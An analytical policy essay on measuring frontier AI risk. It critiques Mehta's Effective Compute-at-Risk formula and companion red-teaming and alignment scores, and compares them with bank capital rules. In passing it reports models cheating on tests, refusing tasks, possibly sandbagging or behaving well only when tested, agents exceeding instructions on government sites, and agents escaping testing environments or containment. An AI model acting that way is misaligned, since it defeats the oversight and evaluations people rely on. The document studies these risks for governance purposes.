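Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating when Irregular tested its cyber abilities. Underestimating a model is more worrying for safety. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mainly those on reverse engineering. Counting each refusal as a failure would have underestimated the model, but AISI tried again until it complied. AISI still thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because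 it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

The strongest argument for keeping compute in the rules is that errors in testing don't affect it. A model can do badly in a test because it refuses, because the tester used poor tools, or because it recognises the test and holds back, but none of this changes the number of operations that went into training it. Compute is therefore a useful check on test scores, even though it is a weak signal of dangerous capability.

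The fit to the 51 model versions shows how such a check might work. It predicts an ECI of about 146 for a model with GPT-4.5's compute and release date. GPT-4.5 actually scored 138, which is noticeably worse than expected because the fit's typical error is about five points. That gap would give a regulator good reason to ask why. In this case the explanation is harmless, since OpenAI hadn't trained the model to reason. For another model, the explanation might be that the testers gave it too few tokens or that it deliberately underperformed.

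The check would miss a distilled model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP that hid its abilities, because its low score would be consistent with its low compute. It also depends on the developer counting all the operations and reporting them honestly. A high test score should therefore bring a model under scrutiny whatever its compute, while a low score alone is a poor reason to stop examining a very large one.

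## Effective Compute-at-Risk: weighting compute by autonomy and reach

Training compute and capability scores don't depend on where a model runs or who uses it. Mehta designed Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) to give a model confined to a laboratory a lower score than an identical copy connected to thousands of company systems. The July 2026 proposal is still untested, and its one worked example uses illustrative numbers.

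### Why start inside AI companies

The proposal covers AI systems that developers use for their own research, testing and production work. Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and internal versions tend to be the most capable and among the least regulated. The EU AI Act imposes some duties while a general-purpose model is in development, but Mehta notes that tools never meant for sale remain largely outside any formal regime. California's SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal models. Starting with internal systems also avoids adding a second layer of rules for released products, although Mehta would extend the proposal to them later.

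OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It explained that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

A company whose model had a high ECAR score would need a larger safety buffer, meaning extra testing, isolation or limits on deployment. A government coordinator would also use the score to help rank reports of security breaches and dangerous behaviour, because a flaw is more urgent in a widely connected model than in an isolated one.

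### The formula

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute in FLOP. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each between 0 and 1, so the result is in "weighted FLOP". Mehta uses this result as a stand-in for the "blast radius" of a misaligned model.

A ranges from 0, for a model that can't act at all, to 1, for a model that matches the industry's most autonomous system so far, with unrestricted tools, the ability to keep working on long tasks, and broad network access. R compares a model with the most widely deployed one and represents the share of users and downstream systems it could affect. Mehta chose relative scales so that 0 and 1 have a natural meaning and the standard changes as the industry does.

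Because the factors are multiplied together, a very small value for any of them makes the score very small. A highly capable model with no outside connections has an R near 0 and therefore an ECAR near 0, although its developer could quickly connect it to other systems. To address this, Mehta has the coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes and sets a small minimum R for any model above a capability threshold. The paper gives no value for either the minimum or the threshold.

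A and R also have confidence intervals, and the safety buffer depends on their upper ends. If a company reveals little about a model, the intervals are wider and the score based on their upper ends is higher. Mehta intends this to penalize secrecy.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies the agents that organisations build for themselves, adds points for similar factors instead of multiplying them. Physical agents such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots get 23 points, including 3 each for autonomy and blast radius, which puts them in the high-risk tier. Cutting blast radius from 3 points to 1 would lower the total to 21, a drop of 9%, whereas cutting reach to a third under ECAR would lower the score by two thirds.

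Multiplication makes more sense for exposure, because a model that can't affect anything exposes nobody to harm, however autonomous it is. But multiplication also makes the score very sensitive to small errors when reach is low. An evaluator who scores R at 0.01 when the right value is 0.03 misses two-thirds of the exposure.

### Model X

Mehta's worked example is Model X, an invented frontier model that works as a research agent inside a large AI company.

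| Factor | Best estimate | Interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | None given | The company disclosed it |
| A | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 | Broad tools, lasting memory and long tasks, but no right to deploy code by itself |
| R | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 | About 400 internal users, but it writes to a software pipeline that production systems depend on |

The best estimate and the high end are:

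3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25 weighted FLOP

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 weighted FLOP

In the example, the strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25. Model X goes into that tier because the high end of its estimate is above the threshold, although the best estimate is below it. According to Mehta, this happened because the company only partly disclosed which tools the model could use, which widened the interval for A.

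The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. (This check and the tests of the formula that follow are original analysis and do not appear in Mehta's paper.) Varying one factor at a time gives these results:

| Case | A | R | ECAR | Top tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.65 × 10^25 | No |
| Best estimate | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10^25 | No |
| High autonomy only | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
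| Maximum autonomy | 1.00 | 0.15 | 4.5 × 10^25 | No |
| High reach only | 0.70 | 0.25 | 5.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Both high | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

Uncertainty about reach is enough to move Model X up a tier, because with A at 0.70, the model enters the top tier once R passes about 0.24. Uncertainty about autonomy could not move it up even if the company disclosed nothing about the model's tools, because A cannot exceed 1.

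This affects the incentive Mehta wants to create. The company could reveal every tool the model has, fix A at exactly 0.70, and still be in the top tier at 5.25 × 10^25. Or it could document the model's reach precisely, stay vague about its tools, and remain in the lower tier at 3.8 × 10^25. In this example, the company withheld information about the tools, but doing so never changes the tier.

Multiplying the two high ends also adds caution, because A and R are unlikely to both be at their high ends if their errors are independent. Combining the two upper margins as independent percentage errors gives a high end of about 5.4 × 10^25, which is only just in the top tier. Mehta doesn't state how confident an evaluator should be that the true value lies inside an interval, so it is unclear how much caution this adds.

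### What a reach of 0.15 means

Model X's value for reach (R) can't be derived from its number of users. If the most widely deployed model had a billion users, Model X's 400 users would give an R of 0.0000004 and an ECAR of 8.4 × 10^19, far below any plausible threshold. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in users counts equally, they would give an R of 0.29 and a best estimate for ECAR of 6.1 × 10^25, which would put Model X in the top tier without any allowance for uncertainty.

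Mehta's 0.15 is between these extremes and seems to be a judgement about the software pipeline. It may be sensible, because one agent that can alter widely used code may affect more people than a popular chatbot. But two careful evaluators could easily disagree by a factor of two, which is enough to change the tier. To address this, Mehta proposes standard tables that would lead any trained evaluator to the same values of A and R. Nobody has written these tables yet. The paper includes them in its first item of future work, a pilot with a single company.

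The tables would have to account for the overlap between autonomy (A) and reach (R). Broad network access is part of the description of A = 1, and it also increases the number of systems a model can affect. If internet access raised a model's R from 0.05 to 0.15 and its A from 0.5 to 0.7, its reach would triple but its ECAR would rise 4.2-fold, partly because the same permission counts twice.

R is also a share of users and systems, not weighted by importance, so a hospital's records system and a photo-editing app could each count as one downstream system. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for deciding who may use which models, handles this with a separate scale for the consequences of failure in a given field. It places systems for biological design, aviation or the control of critical infrastructure in a higher tier than general-purpose systems of equal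 capability. ECAR could include a similar weight in R, but that would need another set of judgements.

### Compute as a ceiling and a multiplier

Since neither A nor R can exceed 1, ECAR can never exceed C. A model with effective compute below 5 × 10^25 FLOP can't enter Mehta's top tier even if it is both the most autonomous and the most widely deployed model in the world. Larger models need progressively less autonomy and reach to get there:

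| Effective compute | Smallest A × R for the top tier | A and R if they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10^26 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 10^27 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched a leading closed model on short hacking tasks, but if C were its estimated raw count of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, its ECAR could be at most a fifth of the top-tier boundary. Using effective compute for C would raise its ECAR, but DeepSeek's methods would have to be at least 5.2 times as efficient as the reference method for V4-Pro to reach the top tier, and more efficient still if A or R were below 1.

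Mehta stresses that the boundary is illustrative, and a pilot could set it lower. But any boundary would exempt models below it, whatever they were connected to. The proposal's separate trigger, based on tests for dangerous capabilities, could still tighten controls on such a model. MAIAM avoids the problem by keeping autonomy on its own scale. A system that works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions moves towards a higher tier even if its capability alone would put it in a lower one.

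Above the ceiling, ECAR rises in direct proportion to C, so ten times the effective compute gives ten times the score, regardless of what the extra compute adds to the model's abilities. In the Llama model families, tenfold more compute with the same recipe implied a time horizon only about four times as long. A particular dangerous ability might appear somewhere within that tenfold increase, or not at all. Mehta gives no evidence that the harm a misaligned model could do rises in proportion to effective compute, and the evidence on capability gives little reason to expect it.

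Proportionality also means that a model with ten times the compute and a tenth of the reach gets the same score. This is doubtful when reach is low because the model is contained, since a more capable model may be better at getting out.

The same proportionality makes scores rise quickly, because frontier effective compute grows 15-fold a year at the central rates given earlier. A closely restricted model with C at 3 × 10^26 and both A and R at 0.1 has an ECAR of 3 × 10^24. A successor one year later, with the same restrictions, would have an ECAR of 4.5 × 10^25, just below the top tier. The tier boundaries would have to rise nearly as fast, or within a few years almost every frontier model would be in the top tier and ECAR would no longer separate connected models from contained ones.

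### The missing error range for C

Mehta gives intervals for autonomy and reach but treats effective compute as exact, though it may be the least certain of the three. The example doesn't name a reference method, and C could differ several-fold depending on which one the company used. If developers' methods have improved threefold a year rather than twofold, C is 2.25 times as large after two years. Moving both A and R from their best estimates to their high ends multiplies the score by only about 2.02.

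With A and R at the high end, Model X drops out of the top tier if its true effective compute is about 22% below the disclosed figure. That is smaller than the 30% error the European Commission allows for raw training compute, which is much easier to measure.

The simplest fix is to treat all three factors alike. If the company could show only that C was between 2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26, the score would use 6 × 10^26, and Model X's high end would double to about 1.3 × 10^26. Companies would then have a reason to publish the method behind their effective-compute figures, and that method is probably more valuable than a precise description of one model's tools. However, a wide interval for C could put nearly every frontier model in the top tier.

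### Scores that depend on other companies

Relative scaling can lower a model's ECAR even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose Model X keeps the same tools, memory and access to the pipeline, but another company builds an agent 40% more autonomous than the previous leader, in whatever units evaluators use. That agent now defines A = 1, so Model X's A falls from 0.70 to 0.50 and its high end from 0.85 to 0.61. Its high-end ECAR drops from 6.4 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25, below the top tier.

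If the new agent replaces an older one that already had an A of 1, the leader's autonomy score doesn't rise either. With compute and reach unchanged, no model's overall score goes up and most go down, even though the industry's systems have become more autonomous. Similarly, if the most widely deployed model doubles the number of users and systems it can affect, the reach score R halves for every other model, even though their actual reach hasn't changed.

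Mehta considers the moving standard appropriate for a system that monitors the whole industry. It helps a coordinator with few staff decide which models to examine first, since it doesn't change how models rank at any one time. It is a poor basis for safeguards on a particular model, because the damage Model X could do doesn't depend on what a rival has built. Comparisons over time are also confusing, since C is absolute while A and R are relative.

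A fixed scale would avoid this. MAIAM has five levels of autonomy, from systems that only respond to prompts (level 0) to those that can acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify their own deployment (level 4). Model X would probably be at level 3 and would stay there until its own permissions changed. But level 4 has no upper limit, so the most autonomous systems can all end up at the same level, and those are the ones a coordinator most needs to compare.

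### Intentions and safeguards

ECAR by itself is a measure of exposure, like the rebuilding cost of a house. It has no term for the probability that a model is misaligned, so two models with the same C, A and R get the same score even if one has behaved well in every test and staff have caught the other sabotaging their code. Mehta covers testing and reliability with two other metrics.

Some safeguards do lower the score. Removing a model's tools reduces A, and isolating it from other systems reduces R. Monitoring reduces neither, although it may limit the damage just as much. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Equivalent models would get the same ECAR whether or not the companies running them had such a system.

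An exposure score that leaves out safeguards shows how much would be at stake if they failed. This is useful because a company can easily overestimate how well its monitoring works. But the words "at risk" in the measure's name make it harder for readers to remember what the score means.

### Mehta's case for a rough estimate

Mehta anticipates several of these objections and calls the definition of ECAR "deliberately coarse". ECAR is modeled on banks' risk-weighted assets, which are also imperfect estimates but still help regulators set requirements. On this view, ECAR is useful because a company has to write down an estimate, accept specific controls that depend on it, and let outsiders review it periodically.

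The documentation requirement is the most convincing part of this defence. To assign an R to every internal model, a company must find out which systems each model can write to and which products depend on them. Security staff could use that inventory even if the final score were worthless. An evaluator could also challenge specific claims, such as that Model X can't deploy code.

The penalty for secrecy is less reliable. It works only when more disclosure could move a model into a lower tier, which Model X shows isn't always the case. It also depends on companies admitting what they don't know. Because a company could report a falsely narrow interval, Mehta proposes that each company publish its own score next to one from the standard tables, and that independent auditors have the right to check both.

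Mehta also raises the objection that the metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. The paper's answer is that pilot exercises would calibrate the metrics and could prove them wrong. Teams would simulate incidents such as an insider stealing a company's internal agent, and observers would measure how quickly the coordinator sorted the reports, how many organisations adopted the fixes, how long the breach lasted and how good the disclosure was. Those results would help evaluate the response system, but they wouldn't show whether a model with twice the ECAR could do twice the damage, or any more damage at all. Testing that would require comparing ECAR scores with how far the effects of real or simulated failures spread.

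### When reach changes without warning

A model's reach normally grows in planned steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, and that employees later use them with access to the internet and company systems. Applying Model X's compute and autonomy to these stages, with invented values of R for the first and last, gives:

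| Stage | R | ECAR |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated research | 0.01 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Use by employees | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10^25 |
| Release as the most widely deployed model | 1.00 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The score rises a hundredfold while training compute stays the same. Mehta's rule for recalculating the score suits planned changes like these. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage and could update R during that review.

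Reach can also change unintentionally. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case (its evidence-based argument that the work was safe) that the model "could not access the live internet", as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The company stopped the training run, then widened the pause to all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October.

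KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the pause as the company's second in three months. Hours before announcing it, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company expects that it will need to pause again as other problems emerge. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, after a series of incidents, the company would stop giving frontier models internet access during training.

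Nobody has published an ECAR for the model involved, but the table suggests how much such an event could change a score. If an evaluator had set R at 0.01 and the model's true reach was briefly closer to 0.15, its exposure during that time was about 15 times the recorded value. Recalculating the score would help only after someone noticed the change. OpenAI's monitors detected it, but a company with weaker monitoring might keep using the old score.

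The high-end rule wouldn't have helped much either. An interval reflects the uncertainty that evaluators know about, and OpenAI had believed that the model had no live internet access. A careful evaluator who accepted the safety case would have given R a low value and a narrow interval. The penalty for secrecy also doesn't apply, because the company didn't know the true figure.

For a model with Model X's compute and autonomy, the floor on R would have to be about 0.24 to put a contained version in the top tier. Mehta gives the connected version only 0.15, so a floor that high would remove any difference in R between isolating the model and letting 400 employees use it. A floor of 0.01 would preserve the difference but leave the contained model with a very low score.

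Companies could instead report two scores for each contained model, one with its intended reach and one with the reach it would have if containment failed. Mehta doesn't propose this, but it would require no new factors in the formula. The first score would still reward a company for isolating a model, and the second would determine how strongly the model had to be isolated and how closely staff had to watch it. The second score matters because containment failures may be fairly common. EconoTimes also reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

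## From an exposure score to safety requirements: the bank-capital model

An exposure score has no effect until a rule attaches consequences to it. Mehta takes that rule from banking, where regulators score how risky a bank's assets are and require capital in proportion to the score.

### Two loans

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. Losses come out of this money first, so a bank with enough capital can still repay its depositors. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international capital standards, and each country writes its own rules to match. As the Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains, each type of asset has a risk weight. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of each asset's value multiplied by its weight. The bank must hold capital equal to at least a set percentage of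 that total.

Suppose a bank lends $300,000 to each of two home buyers, one buying a $750,000 home and the other a $310,000 home. WOCCU, an international association of credit unions, lists Basel mortgage weights that rise from 20% for loans of up to half the home's value to 70% for loans of more than its full value. The last column uses the 6% minimum for the main category of capital.

| Loan | Share of home's value | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed |
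|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $300,000 | 40% | 20% | $60,000 | $3,600 |
| Second, $300,000 | 97% | 50% | $150,000 | $9,000 |
| Total, $600,000 | – | – | $210,000 | $12,600 |

The second loan needs two and a half times as much capital because the bank would probably recover less by selling the home if the borrower stopped paying.

In ECAR, effective compute replaces the loan amount, and autonomy multiplied by reach replaces the risk weight. A higher score requires a larger safety buffer instead of more capital. This buffer can include extra testing, isolation, tool restrictions, regular audits and limits on deployment. Mehta describes the buffers as proportional to risk but gives no formula like the 6% rule. The worked example uses tiers and minimum scores.

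### Model X's other two scores

Unlike a bank's risk weights, ECAR does not reflect how likely a failure is. Mehta therefore adds measures of how thoroughly people have tested the model and how reliably it behaves. Model X, the hypothetical research agent, falls short on both.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours count the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its flaws. Each group's hours are multiplied by one weight for its independence from the developer and another for its access to the model:

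weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors, can fine-tune the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute, can only send queries at a high rate | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | – | – | 588 |

A model in the top ECAR tier needs at least 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The company could close the gap with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff or 840 from the contractors. If it gave the government institute full access, each of the institute's hours would have a weight of 1 instead of 0.4. The formula therefore rewards companies for opening their models to outsiders, which is probably its best feature.

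It has gaps, though. A company could reach 1,000 with 3,334 hours of in-house testing and no outside testers. Mehta's description also mentions weighting testers by skill, but the formula has no term for it, so a novice's hour counts as much as an expert's. Testers don't learn much from repeating an old attack, and Mehta would have a pilot discount such repetition. The count measures effort, and Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model isn't always safer.

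The Alignment Robustness Score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint. It combines results from hostile prompts and long tasks. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. It reliably refuses hostile prompts but becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

Mehta doesn't specify how to combine the two kinds of result, which could affect whether a model passes. Suppose Model X scored 0.95 on hostile prompts and 0.29 on long tasks. Equal weights give 0.62, but a 70% weight on the prompts gives 0.752, just above the floor. Model X is an agent that works on long tasks, so its score on those is more relevant. A separate floor for each kind of test would stop a high score on one from offsetting a low score on the other, though a model that recognises tests and behaves well only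 during them could still pass both.

### The restrictions on Model X

With its high ECAR and two low scores, Model X faces four restrictions. It can write only to an approved list of systems. It loses access to the software pipeline until an independent audit is complete. The company can't give it more users or tools. Independent testers must evaluate the model before anyone reconsiders its tier, and their hours count toward the 412 it still needs. Like the ECAR boundary, the floors of 1,000 hours and 0.75 are illustrative.

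The two extra scores also prevent a company from lowering its requirements by skipping tests, because low testing hours raise those requirements.

The restrictions can lower the score that triggered them, a problem bank capital doesn't have because raising capital leaves the risk weights of a bank's loans unchanged. When Model X loses access to the pipeline, its reach falls, because that access was the main reason for giving it a reach of 0.15. Suppose the high-end reach drops from 0.25 to 0.05. The high-end ECAR is then 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25, about a quarter of the top-tier boundary. Because the coordinator recalculates the score whenever reach changes, the restriction would take the model out of the tier that justified it, and restoring access would put it back. The mandatory evaluation delays this cycle but doesn't remove it. The coordinator could avoid it by scoring the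 deployment the company wants, without counting any restrictions the rules have imposed.

### Systemically important developers

Regulators make banks hold extra capital if they are so large and connected that their failure would threaten the whole financial system. Mehta proposes an equivalent label, Systemically Important AI Institution, for companies whose failure or compromise would have serious effects across the AI industry. The criteria are the capability of a company's models, its share of computing power, and how many other organisations depend on it. Both developers and major providers of computing power could qualify.

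The label would raise safety requirements across the whole company, regardless of any one model's score. This suits a company with 20 moderately connected agents, none of which reaches the top tier alone. It also spares small developers the heaviest requirements. But the proposal sets no numerical criteria, and Mehta notes that such designations are politically fragile even in finance. US regulators tightened their guidance for non-bank financial companies in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026.

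### The Capability Surge Index

Bank regulators can also raise capital requirements when lending grows unusually fast and lower them in quieter periods. They start from a published indicator, the gap between the ratio of credit to national income and its long-run trend, and then use their judgement. Mehta's equivalent indicator for AI is the Capability Surge Index. Its main input is how fast the summed ECAR of the systemically important developers' frontier models has recently changed. Two faster-moving inputs are whether models have crossed danger levels declared in advance and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests for agents. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten the buffers.

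An invented industry with three developers shows what the sum can miss.

| Developer | Effective compute | Autonomy | Reach | ECAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^26 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Sum | – | – | – | 3.0 × 10^26 |

Suppose each developer has a 10% chance in a given year of a flaw that lets an attacker take over its model. If the three built their systems separately and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If all three use the same agent software and the flaw is in that software, the chance is 1 in 10. A failure of the whole industry is therefore 100 times more likely in the second case, even though the summed ECAR (3.0 × 10^26) and the average exposure that fails each year (3.0 × 10^25) are the same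 in both.

None of the index's three inputs would detect the shared software. Mehta would have the coordinator's staff watch for connections between companies, such as common training data, cloud providers and outside tools, or employees who move between them. A warning would go out if, for example, the same type of attack worked against two companies within one reporting period, but by then the flaw would already have appeared twice. A list of which developers use which software could reveal the danger earlier, but Mehta concedes that the necessary measurements don't exist and that banking took decades to build its own.

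Relative scaling causes a different problem, because it makes the sum respond strangely when autonomy changes:

| Change, with compute and reach constant | Summed ECAR | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All three become 50% more autonomous | 3.0 × 10^26 | None |
| Only Alder, the leader, becomes 50% more autonomous | 2.3 × 10^26 | −22% |
| Only Cedar, the least autonomous, becomes 50% more autonomous | 3.6 × 10^26 | +20% |

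If every developer advances equally, the autonomy scores stay at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and their sum doesn't change. If only the leader advances, the sum falls, so this input alone would suggest relaxing the buffers even though the most autonomous system had become more autonomous. The sum rises when a weaker developer catches up.

The test scores could correct this if they use a fixed scale. A measure such as METR's time horizon would rise if all three models could complete longer tasks. The danger levels would reflect the advance only if it took some model across one of them. Neither would register a rise in reach. If all three developers doubled the number of systems their models could affect, the relative scores and test results would stay the same. An absolute count of connected users and systems would show the increase. Mehta gives no weights for combining the three inputs, so it is unclear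 whether a steep rise in test scores would outweigh a falling sum.

Mehta would also relax the buffers when progress slows, partly because rules that visibly loosen in quiet periods may be more likely to survive a change of government. Relaxing them is less convincing for AI than for banks, because borrowers repay risky loans or banks write them off, but a model that could help someone make a weapon during a surge in progress can still do so afterwards.

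### How banks scored their own risks

Since 2007, many large banks have been able to calculate risk weights with their own statistical models, subject to a supervisor's approval. The results are the best available evidence of what companies do when a risk score determines their obligations.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared how 32 large banking groups assessed the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. The groups largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed on how risky each one was. These differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio from a typical 10% by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, although 22 of the 32 banks stayed within 1 point. They disagreed most about governments. The Basel Committee suggests that such differences arise partly because there is little data on borrowers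 that rarely default.

The same study also found that, across more than 100 banks, differences in what the banks owned accounted for up to three quarters of the variation in average credit-risk weights. The weights therefore contained a good deal of information, although the remaining variation was large enough to matter.

Evaluators of AI models would probably also agree more on rankings than on levels. Rankings would be enough to decide which model to examine first, but disagreement about levels is a bigger problem for tier boundaries, which depend on the level. Evaluators would also have even less data to check scores against than banks have on government defaults, since there is no record of large failures by misaligned models.

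Honest disagreement doesn't explain all the differences between banks' risk estimates. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used German loan records from the years when banks were moving to the new system one group of loans at a time. This let them compare two banks' estimates, made in the same year, of the chance that the same company would default. Only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it needed, and that estimate was 22% to 29% lower. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

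The low estimates were also wrong. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Interest rates on the loans were similar to or higher than those on loans outside the new system, which suggests that banks knew about the risk. The underestimates were largest where a lower figure saved the most capital, and they were larger when banks had more discretion over their models.

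The problem was concentrated in loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues found no significant change when an existing loan moved to the new system, so the banks apparently weren't rewriting old estimates. They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. ECAR could go wrong in the same way without an AI company lying about its current models. The company could design its next agent so that the scoring tables gave it a low reach, for instance by routing the agent's changes through another program that the tables didn't count.

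Regulators have since reduced the problem, but slowly. According to EBA (2026), the European Banking Authority's latest comparison of banks' models, estimates of default risk have become more alike for several types of loan since 2015, but estimates of how much a bank loses after a default show no clear trend. Supervisors judged that 10% to 13% of estimates for several types of loan were too low without justification, while unjustified overestimates rarely exceeded 5%. Random errors alone should be about as common in both directions. EBA began its programme to fix the models in 2016 and planned to finish most of it by January 2022, but some banks were still working on it in 2026.

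### Simple ratios

Because banks can distort risk weights, regulators also use the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without weighting them by risk. The Basel Committee sets the minimum at 3%. For the two mortgages, that means 3% of $600,000, or $18,000, more than the $12,600 required by the risk weights. A bank with only these loans would have to hold the $18,000.

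The simple leverage ratio predicted bank failures surprisingly well in the 2008 financial crisis. In a sample of about 100 of the world's largest banks, those that failed had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios didn't differ significantly. Aikman et al. also found that simple indicators often predicted the failure of large banks better than complex ones. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, but that both ratios were important for smaller ones.

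In simulations, Aikman et al. found that simple measures are more likely to outperform complex ones when there is little data for fitting a complex model and when extreme losses are relatively common. AI meets the first condition and may well meet the second.

The closest AI counterpart to a leverage ratio is a plain compute threshold, which ignores autonomy and reach. Regulators could require basic safeguards for every model above a set amount of training compute and use ECAR only to add to them. A company then couldn't avoid all the requirements by reporting a low reach. Mehta doesn't propose this extension of the banking model, although the small minimum value for reach has a similar purpose.

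Compute would be a weaker backstop than the leverage ratio, because a bank's exposures, unlike a developer's compute, are in the same unit as the losses they can cause. Unweighted rules also weaken the incentive to reduce risk, which is a good argument for using weighted and unweighted measures together. A bank that must hold the same capital for safe and risky loans has a reason to prefer the risky ones, which pay more interest. Likewise, a developer that faces the same rules however well it isolates a model has less reason to isolate it.

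### Output floors and standard tables

The Basel Committee's other remedy is the output floor. A bank may use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The two mortgages have standard risk-weighted assets of $210,000. If the bank's own model gave $100,000, the floor would raise that to $152,250 (0.725 × $210,000), and the capital requirement would be $9,135 instead of $6,000. The bank can therefore reduce its requirement by at most 27.5% by using its own model.

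In Mehta's version, the score from the standard tables would be the floor, and companies would face penalties for significant misreporting. Banks already have a rule like the proposed requirement to publish both scores. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* explains that the 2017 standards require banks that use internal models to report the standard figures too, so investors can see how much difference the models make.

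Mehta doesn't give a percentage for the AI floor, and 72.5% would work badly with tiers. If the standard tables gave Model X its high-end score of 6.4 × 10^25, a company whose own estimate was lower could report as little as 0.725 × 6.4 × 10^25, or 4.6 × 10^25, which is below the top tier. A 27.5% discount lets a bank hold somewhat less capital, but it could free Model X from all the top-tier restrictions. Regulators would do better to use the higher of the two scores, at least until there is evidence that companies' own estimates are more accurate.

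In 2017 the Basel Committee removed internal models from its capital rules for operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. It had found such losses hard to predict, especially fines for misconduct. Banks now use a standard formula based on their income and their losses over the past ten years. Operational risk is probably the bank risk most similar to the risk from a malfunctioning AI agent, which is a reason to doubt company-specific estimates of autonomy and reach.

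US regulators want to go further. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes their 2023 plan, which required large banks to calculate risk-weighted assets in two ways, with a 72.5% floor. The March 2026 proposal requires only one calculation. According to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, the largest banks could no longer use internal models for credit and operational risk, but could still use them for market risk, without an output floor. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules.

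### Where the analogy fails

One of several differences Mehta lists between AI and banking is that AI companies have no balance sheet for capability. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor who finds a mismatch knows something is wrong. No such equation holds for capability, because a developer can copy a model without giving up the original, and distillation can pass much of its ability to a competitor. An auditor can check parts of an ECAR score, such as chip records or a list of a model's permissions, but there is no total that the parts must match.

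Investors and lenders also judge banks constantly. If investors suspect that a bank has hidden losses, its share price falls and lenders demand higher interest, often before regulators act. No comparable market price reflects the danger of an AI model. Investors value AI companies mainly on expected profits, and much of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on people who own no shares.

Another difference is that credit cycles last for years, while Mehta expects AI capability to change substantially within weeks or a few quarters. The buffers would normally depend on recent averages, which are harder to game than a single measurement. But a model that crossed a declared danger level in a test would face tighter controls at once. That may be fast enough for one model, but correcting a flawed scoring method takes longer, and Europe's bank regulators have spent a decade on it.

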